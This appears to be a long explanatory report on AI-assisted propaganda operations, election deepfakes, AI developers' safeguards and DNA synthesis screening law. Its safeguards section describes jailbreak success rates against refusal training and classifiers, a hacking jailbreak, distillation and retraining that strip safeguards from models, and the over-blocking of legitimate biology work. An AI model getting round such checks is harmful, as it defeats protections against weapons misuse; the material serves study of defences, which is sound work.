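| Russian state-media desks | Articles and broadcast text | One post with about 2,000 views, some text aired | Not rated |

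The two companies seem to apply category three differently. OpenAI looks for some sign that real audiences have picked up the material. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in category three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. By OpenAI's standard, that operation would probably be in category two.

### Large output and few readers

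According to Anthropic, an Istanbul technology company sold access to the Malaysian platform. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on race, religion and royalty. The operators also fabricated intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

The platform's own dashboards recorded millions of views for one senior official's account. But the platform existed partly to manufacture views, and somebody had requested a million artificial ones for the prime minister's account. Customers could easily mistake such figures for public support, so these operations may also deceive the clients who pay for them. OpenAI similarly thought the Argentine campaign seemed designed more to look popular than to become popular.

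One person with 29 Claude accounts ran the operation in Bangladesh and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and were meant for livestreams to rural supporters who could not read well. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for them. A program requested 15 headlines and three stories at a time, so 100 runs would account for all the known output. When stories are this easy to produce, their number is weak evidence of how much effort or money an operator has.

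These cases may make AI propaganda look less effective than it is. Anthropic often finds operations while they are still being set up, and it banned the French agency before the network could build an audience. An operation that avoided detection for longer would have had more time to find readers and would be missing from Anthropic's list.

### Borrowing an audience

In 2024 Nimmo said that AI helped operators to write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Anthropic's 2026 cases support this. The organisations with the widest genuine reach already had a radio station, a television channel or a news agency.

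The station in the Central African Republic is the clearest example. An investigation by the project All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded it in 2017. Listeners heard pro-Russian scripts in the normal schedule, from what seemed to be a local newsroom.

In Moldova, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the state news agency RIA Novosti published the articles. Other outlets repeated them, which made their claims look independently confirmed. The same person helped spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the September 2025 parliamentary election.

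One Telegram post that matched Claude's text had about 2,000 views. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude, so this figure doesn't show how many people the whole effort reached. Sandu's party kept its majority, so the false claims did not decide the election against it, but the party might have won by more without them.

Anthropic linked each of the three accounts in the Iranian cases to a state propaganda institution. The operators used Claude to plan campaigns, invent personas and write posts that hid their official origin. During the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel, one campaign attributed false claims to Western research organisations, including RAND. Another paid for promotion on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, some of them tied to the Revolutionary Guards. Much of the visible audience may therefore have already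 supported the government.

An operation can also gain a news outlet's readers and some of its credibility by deceiving an editor into publishing a fabricated story. Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) describes a different Iranian operation, which OpenAI disclosed in October. It used seven invented reporters to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* follows one of these reporters. It is still unclear how many people read the stories.

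### OpenAI's other 2026 cases

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation built around a self-described community of experts based in Israel. Its website published a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site attributed to experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes with the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site, so AI was a small part of the deception. Most posts had few views, though the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of category three.

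OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that probably came from China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Neither attracted much genuine engagement, and OpenAI put the tariff campaign in category one. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest in how the public sees opposition to them. Its own evidence suggests that the operators used a worry Americans already had and had no visible effect on it.

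In an earlier case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement tried to turn people against Japan's prime minister, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI later noted that China's strategy for such operations emphasises open-weight Chinese models that operators run themselves. No American company would see that work, so the published cases could be a small and unusual part of what China does.

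### A propaganda site before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren compared a real operation before and after it adopted AI. They studied DCWeekly, a site with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet and started using an OpenAI model in September 2023.

After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed articles from both periods to survey participants, who found the later ones about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI therefore seems to have increased output without reducing quality.

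The researchers studied only one site and had no comparison site, so they could not rule out other causes, such as a bigger budget or new managers. They measured what the site published and how people responded when shown it. If few people visited the site, twice as many articles might have made little difference.

### What researchers found after the 2024 elections

Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024, and many commentators had predicted a large number of *deepfakes*, realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI-generated disinformation that went viral during that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections. After the American presidential election, *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), by Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the institute, reported no evidence that such material had changed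 the result, but also that there was too little data on how it affected voters.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 known cases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half were not intended to deceive voters. They argued that people could have produced most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for example by editing a real video or giving it a false caption.

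Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Fact-checkers examine only some of what people post, and they can miss a convincing fake. All three counts are based mainly on public material, so they would not include a false recording that spread through private messages.

### Romania's annulled vote

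On 6 December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, two days before the run-off. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been well behind in most polls, had come first with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Intelligence documents that the government released described coordinated TikTok accounts, hidden payments to influencers, and cyberattacks.

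The court mentioned the improper use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign, but the released documents were mostly about people and accounts promoting Georgescu in a coordinated way and TikTok not treating him as a political candidate. They did not estimate how many votes the promotion had won or establish that AI-generated content was important to his success, though some people have since presented the case as an election that AI overturned.

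It was also unclear who had paid for all of the promotion. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that tax investigators had traced part of the TikTok promotion to a campaign funded by the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's mainstream rivals. The court could annul the vote without settling these questions because it was judging whether the election had been fair, and a campaign can break the rules without changing the result.

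### First assessments of the 2026 midterms

AI was part of ordinary, open campaigning in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, which implies a 2024 total of about $62,000 or less. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 per cent of the advertisements.

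In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) counted $80 million in spending by a month before the vote, or nearly half a million dollars per ad. The French agency published thousands of articles that drew little engagement, whereas the American campaigns made far fewer ads but paid to put them in front of voters.

The election results show no sign of a large benefit from AI-generated ads. Republicans suffered heavy losses, and James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

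Losing an election does not prove that the advertisements failed, since the losses might have been worse without them. A party that expects to lose may also spend more on attack advertisements. To measure what AI added, researchers would have to compare an AI-generated advertisement with a conventional one that had the same message, budget and audience. If the AI version is cheaper but equally persuasive, its main effect is to leave the campaign more money for airtime.

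### Why changed votes are hard to count

The ballot is secret, so researchers have to rely on what people say about their votes, and many people don't know what changed their minds. People also choose much of what they see, which can make a propaganda channel look more powerful than it is. If 80 per cent of a channel's followers vote for the party it supports, but 78 per cent already supported that party when they joined, the channel can have won over only a few.

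Comparing targeted districts with untargeted ones has a similar problem. An operator may target districts where opinion is already shifting, and the districts also differ in their candidates, local news and economies. A one-point difference in vote share could easily have nothing to do with the operation.

Randomly assigning who sees an operation's content would make the groups comparable, but detecting a small effect would still take a very large study. Suppose the content shifts a candidate's vote share by half a percentage point among people who see it, in an evenly divided electorate. Researchers would need about 157,000 voters in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, whereas an ordinary opinion poll surveys about 1,000 people.

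An effect too small to detect could still decide a close election. In Romania's annulled first round, fewer than 3,000 votes separated the second-placed candidate, who qualified for the run-off, from the third. Almost anything in the campaign could have changed which of them went through. A finding of "no evidence that AI changed the result" is therefore fairly strong when the winner's margin was large, but weak when it was a few thousand votes.

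### Exaggerated fears or the wrong measure

The record so far supports people who thought the fears were exaggerated. Most documented operations reached few real readers, and researchers who looked for a decisive effect in 2024 did not find one. In 2026, heavy spending on AI advertisements did not prevent large losses. Simon, Altay and Mercier predicted roughly this in 2023, based on their demand argument.

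The main reply is that views and votes are the wrong measures, because an operation could make people less willing to believe anything, including accurate reports, without moving them towards either party. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry about voters doubting what is real. Election officials share this concern because they value public trust most, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026).

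Politicians can use doubt about what is real to dismiss genuine evidence. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so video evidence may now be easier to dismiss. Chatbots are not much help in checking whether a video is real. Ahmed reports that most chatbots in a Brennan Center study could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

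A fall in trust is also hard to attribute to deepfakes, because confidence in elections depends too on whether a person's side won and on what politicians say about the count. If a survey shows that trust fell after an election with many deepfakes, researchers cannot separate these causes without a comparison group.

Counts of public posts also leave out private conversations. One operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group copied a real activist's Telegram account. Claude imitated his style from about 8,400 of his posts and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. Anthropic put the operation in category two. That may be right for its public reach, but people who think they are talking to someone they know may be much easier to persuade than strangers scrolling past a post. These conversations could also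 endanger contacts inside Iran, even if they weren't persuaded.

Ordinary chatbots are another private source of political information, though still a fairly small one. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In two collections of chatbot queries, 5 to 18 per cent were political, and people asked for facts much more often than for advice on how to vote.

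In a separate test, about 92 to 95 per cent of answers about when, where and how to vote were right, with lower accuracy in Spanish. If every adult in that 8 per cent asked one such question, between four and six in every 1,000 American adults would get a wrong answer. Some would notice the mistake or check elsewhere, but others might miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place. Voters can lose their vote this way even if nobody tried to persuade or deceive them, and neither the Breakout Scale nor a count of deepfakes would include these cases.

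## Safeguards that AI developers build and how well they work

AI developers' technical safeguards mainly target weapons, because a request for 50 political posts looks much the same whether it comes from a campaign volunteer or a propaganda agency. Developers choose what a model learns from and train it to refuse dangerous requests. They can also use a second model to check its conversations, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and restrict who gets the most capable versions.

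### Removing dangerous material from training data

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. If the collection contains almost nothing about hazardous biology, the model should be able to reveal little about it, however someone asks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

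Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms associated with hazardous biology, and more than 90 per cent of documents contained too few to need further checking. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search caught, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage of training. In a later stage, the classifier would have kept nearly half of what the word search caught, so a word list alone removes a lot of harmless science.

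The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests but did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology that offered no list of answers. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had.

The protection fails if the model can look up what it never learned. Filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with such a passage could read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps, though a novice might still need the model to explain it. The models were also small and deliberately not built to compete with leading ones. A much more capable model might work out the missing facts from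 the rest of biology, and nobody has published a comparable test on one.

Filtering also withholds knowledge from vaccine researchers. A company could avoid this by keeping the sensitive material in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users.

Filtering training data is unlikely to help much against manipulation. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, because other researchers got disappointing results from filtering out toxic text. Persuasion is probably more like rudeness, since examples of it appear in almost every kind of writing.

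### Training models to refuse

After the first stage of training, developers reward a model for declining dangerous requests. This teaches the model when to withhold knowledge but doesn't remove it, so a user who disguises a request well enough may get an answer. A technique for getting past a model's safeguards is called a *jailbreak*.

In February 2025 Anthropic reported that 86 per cent of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model protected only by refusal training. The attempts were deliberately strong, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would have answered a dangerous question asked plainly. But a determined attacker would also use strong attempts. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office got past the refusals of all four chatbots they tested.

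Companies say less about how often refusals obstruct legitimate work. On its help page for the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but does not say how often this happens.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is separate from the main model, so it can block harmful content even when the main model doesn't refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable, and had a language model generate many examples of both. They used these examples to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the main model wrote them. The second classifier could stop an answer partway through. To cover a new danger, the company can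 change the rules and generate new examples.

In the February 2025 test, adding classifiers cut the success rate of the jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The system refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23 per cent, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026). They aimed to reduce the computation and make the system harder to defeat.

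Their new classifier reads the request and the answer together, because an answer's meaning can depend on the question. A cheaper check decides which conversations it needs to read. This check, a *linear probe*, uses numbers that the main model has already computed while writing. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. If the probability is high enough, the separate classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

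final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier as suspicious, and the classifier cleared about 99 per cent of that. The whole system therefore flagged only 0.05 per cent of traffic.

They also paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks in this system and three earlier designs. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

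| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly saves a lot of computing power, but it reduces wrongly blocked work by less than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares the final system's rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. Its own measurement of the 2025 design was 0.073 per cent, so the fairer comparison is a fall of about a third.

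It is also less certain that the final system is harder to defeat. If it were as vulnerable as the 2025 design, testers would find between three and four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on average, but about 12 per cent of the time they would find one or none by chance. Paid testers also may not represent the strongest attackers. In the two-stage design without a probe, none of them found a *universal* jailbreak, one that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

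A successful jailbreak can still produce poor answers. Two jailbreaks that worked against the 2025 design reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find others that lower the model's performance less.

### Who bears the cost of blocking

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is an average over all requests, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. If one request in 200 concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals were among those requests, the system would refuse 10 per cent of them.

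Claude Fable 5's safeguards affected some users much more than others. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions when it launched in June. But the company chose to block almost all biology questions because it feared that the model could significantly help an attacker and it had not yet trained a more precise classifier. It says waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

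The classifiers route these questions to a weaker Claude model instead of refusing them, and notify the user. This frustrates users less than a refusal, but it reduces the danger only if the weaker model can't help much. All the biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September involved models weaker than Fable.

In August the company retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related interventions by about 85 per cent, mostly by letting through everyday health and education questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers can't use Fable 5 for their main work.

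The company blocks some of these requests deliberately, as a safety margin. The classifier stops requests that are very likely harmless if they resemble ones that might be harmful. Requests about drug development often do, because drug research can involve toxins. For example, scientists developed captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

Developers also have to update classifiers when someone finds a new way past them. On 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after the US government imposed export controls on them. The government acted because of a jailbreak related to hacking, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The new classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, which is good evidence that the company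 fixed a known weakness but little evidence of how the classifier would handle an untried technique.

### Why most people a classifier flags are innocent

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag legitimate scientists if hardly anyone is planning an attack. Suppose that 100,000 people use a model for biology and ten of them want to build a weapon. If the classifier flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 1,000 innocent people.

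The table shows how the result changes with fewer false alarms or more dangerous users. All the numbers are invented.

| Dangerous users in 100,000 | Innocent users wrongly flagged | Dangerous people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |

The classifier is equally accurate in the first and last rows. A flagged user is much more likely to be dangerous in the last row only because dangerous users are 100 times as common there. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a classifier's value. A classifier that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.99 per cent of users in the first row but would miss all ten attackers.

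A company's response to a flag should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Sending 1,000 innocent people's questions to a slightly weaker model may be acceptable if it hinders nine attackers. Banning users or reporting them to the police would require much stronger evidence, which must come from outside the flagged message.

### Monitoring accounts

A person's behavior over many conversations can provide further evidence. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default to detect attacks spread across several requests and study new jailbreaks. It says it logs every time an employee looks at the data, doesn't train models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

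This is a drawback for hospitals, law firms and drug companies with confidential records. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an alternative in which the records stay in the customer's cloud storage. Automated checks still run on them, but by default the customer's staff do any human review. That protects confidentiality but relies on the customer to investigate its own employees.

Companies can count the accounts they banned but not the dangerous users they missed, so monitoring has no published success rate. Bans interrupted several weapons-related projects, but at least one banned operator soon returned.

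### Trusted access for verified researchers

Companies can also check who users are before any misuse occurs. Trusted access programmes loosen restrictions for vetted users, so biologists can do some of the work that classifiers would otherwise block. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser restrictions in their field. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists separate verification programmes for life scientists and for people who defend computer systems.

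OpenAI has several levels of access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants for ordinary models with fewer restrictions to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The terms also cover protection against insiders, including a named person responsible for monitoring access, and require the applicant's organisation to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. According to OpenAI's help page, approved users of its special access programme get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons.

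OpenAI offers its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, only to approved organisations. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says these organisations must do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit use to approved people in secure systems. The company opened the programme to American businesses in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

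In the same invented example, suppose all 1,009 people whom the classifier flagged apply for trusted access. The company approves 900 of the 1,000 innocent applicants and one of the nine dangerous ones. Most of the scientists can work again, and eight attackers remain blocked. But the ninth can now use a more helpful model than before, so approved users still need monitoring.

Neither company has published how often its checks reject honest applicants or admit dangerous ones. Checks on credentials are probably good at excluding novices, who have none. They offer less protection against a trained scientist with a respectable employer, such as the one the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. Institutions with lawyers and security staff are the most likely to qualify, so small laboratories may not get access even if their work is harmless. In September 2026 Mythos 5.1 was available only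 to certain American organisations, although Anthropic planned to include foreign ones.

### How company frameworks trigger stronger protection

Every safeguard costs money or obstructs someone's work, so developers try to match protection to the danger. The largest companies have published *safety frameworks*, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and commit each company to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one.

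In 2025 two companies took precautions before they were sure that their models were dangerous. In May Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make weapons that could cause mass casualties. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "high" capability in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind had warned that a successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's own threshold within months.

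Acting early makes sense because low test scores are weak evidence of safety and trials take months. It also means a model's protection level doesn't prove the model is dangerous. Active Site's trial that summer found no significant benefit for novices.

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5 in 2026, the company widened them to most of biology and chemistry because it had grown concerned about well-resourced groups and because its models could now do more real scientific work.

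Mythos 5.1, released in September, was more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that it was still below the next risk tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy and kept the same safeguards. For version 5.2, Anthropic kept the division between a public model with strong biology safeguards and a restricted one for approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

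Protection under such a framework increases in steps, but a model's abilities can grow a good deal between steps. The company also runs the tests, decides whether a model has reached the threshold and can change the threshold. Outsiders often can't check these decisions, such as OpenAI's decision to lower GPT-5's risk rating.

### Disagreement over persuasion

The frameworks differ most over political manipulation. OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and hacking. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

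By contrast, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe, large-scale harm.

OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for severe, measurable harms that are new and either sudden or irreversible. The evidence on persuasion fits this description only partly. Most of the change in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had disappeared within months, which supports OpenAI's decision not to track persuasion. But countries rarely rerun elections, so a change that lasts until election day can help decide who governs for years.

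The two approaches differ in when a company has to act. Under OpenAI's approach, investigators look for misuse after a model's release, and a high score on a persuasion test would not by itself trigger stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's approach could trigger them before release, but only if the company can decide which test result counts as dangerous. A model would reach a threshold based on a single open conversation much more easily than one based on weeks of covert argument, which had far less effect in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

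Both approaches are better suited to restraining customers than the company itself. If the owner of a popular assistant wanted to influence its users, that owner would also be responsible for applying the framework.

### What happens when anyone can download the model

Classifiers, monitoring, bans and trusted access all require the developer to run the model on its own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these safeguards. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but the user can remove that with further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that earlier attempts to make such safeguards permanent had consistently failed within several hundred training steps or fewer. The developer can't recall downloaded copies if it later discovers a danger.

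O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to twelve months. If that gap persists, restricting a closed model delays wide access to its abilities by about a year at most, unless developers of open models also limit what they release. Developers could shorten the delay through *distillation*, which means training a new model on a stronger one's answers. They can then release the new model without the original's safeguards. The only misuse of a Fable or Mythos model in Anthropic's September disclosure was distillation, and the company has since made the technique harder to use.

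The case for openness is also strong. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model in ways that a company would rarely permit with a closed one. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study how filtering affects them internally. Open models also spread power more widely, because scientists who don't qualify for trusted access can still use them, and no single company decides which political positions people can use them to argue for. If people can already download a model of similar ability, releasing another adds little danger.

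In biology, the most worrying open systems may be specialized tools and datasets rather than chatbots. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND study of possible safeguards, told Axios that openly available biological tools and datasets, including those from universities, concern her more than the ones drug companies keep private. Owens (2026) notes in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that restricting the open ones could slow science. Guerra wants large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can use the data most open to misuse. She also thinks AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

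A developer can test before release how dangerous an altered copy of its model might become. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI retrained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered versions remained less capable than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "high" capability threshold, and OpenAI released the models. This test is more realistic than one that leaves the safeguards in place, but it can't account for better retraining methods invented after release.

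Filtering the training data is the most promising protection that still works after someone downloads a model. O'Brien and colleagues combined it with *circuit breaking*, which disrupts how a model internally processes dangerous subjects. Circuit breaking alone quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the model, even on ordinary encyclopaedia text. But it stopped filtered models from using dangerous information that someone supplied, which filtering alone could not do. The two methods together still failed against an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. The researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats, but this worked no better than filtering alone.

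The researchers think the main obstacle for an attacker may be finding good material to retrain a filtered model, since the computing power for a few thousand more training steps is cheap. The relatively harmless collection of documents and test questions they used cost its creators more than $200,000. Assembling a dangerous one could require more money and considerable expertise. Filtering is therefore likely to hinder novices more than experts, who could assemble the material themselves and need the model's help less.

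## Laws and controls outside the AI system

Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model still has to get DNA, chemicals or an audience from somebody else. Governments can regulate the suppliers and platforms that provide these, whichever model the person used. Since 2025 some governments have also placed legal duties on the companies that develop AI.

### Checking who orders DNA

Biologists often buy DNA instead of making it. They send a supplier the sequence they want as text, and the supplier builds the molecule and mails it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls synthesis a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical.

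Under synthesis screening, software compares each order with a list of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier's staff examine the order and check who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. They then fill the order, refuse it or report it. American guidance, which the health department explains in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, also recommends that everyone involved keep records of transfers of such material.

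The customer check is essential because vaccine developers have good reasons to order sequences of concern. A supplier has the customer's name and delivery address and can call their employer, whereas a chatbot often has little more than the words of the request.

DNA synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s, and the US government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Cost has been an obstacle, and so has confidentiality, since a drug company may not want outsiders to see its designs. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents a free, automated system that keeps customers' orders private. Its developers hope this will persuade governments to require screening where they have been reluctant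 to burden their companies. They also argue that the Biological Weapons Convention, which already bans such weapons, may oblige its members to require free screening.

### A test with AI-designed proteins

AI design software can propose altered versions of a natural protein. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DNA suppliers' screening tools would recognise such versions of proteins of concern. The tools did not detect them reliably. The researchers then developed and deployed software patches, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work like the originals. Four commercial suppliers took part, according to *The Paraphrase Project*.

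Few safeguards against AI misuse have evidence this good, because the team measured a weakness, fixed the tools and measured again. But the study was done on computers, so it only predicted which altered proteins would work. It also measured only whether software raises an alarm, and a supplier's staff still have to respond correctly.

Design software keeps improving, so suppliers will need to repeat such tests. Researchers are also working on new checks. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes judging a sequence by what it would do, starting with toxins. Google DeepMind has built a prototype that puts a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into AI-generated proteins without making them work less well. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* suggests suppliers could use the watermark to learn more about where an order came from.

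### Screening rules in the US, the EU and the UK

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised.

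The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test suppliers by posing as an adversary. A research group that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, which gives administrators a strong reason to police purchases.

The policy binds only those who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding, so the policy should reach about three-quarters of it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. HEAL Security reproduced a June 2026 open letter asking for such a law, signed by the heads of major AI companies, some of AI's critics and many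 life scientists. AI companies have an interest in a remedy that mostly regulates another industry, but the request is more persuasive because some of their critics signed it too.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes several American biosecurity specialists on the new policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder and to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers.

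The European Union has no screening law yet, but the European Commission proposed one in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. The screening rules would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue, and they expect adoption in 2027. The proposal would also set up an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*.

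Britain relies on DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), which is voluntary. According to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), ministers were considering legislation by August 2026, and one option was to amend existing laws to make suppliers establish whether customers were legitimate.

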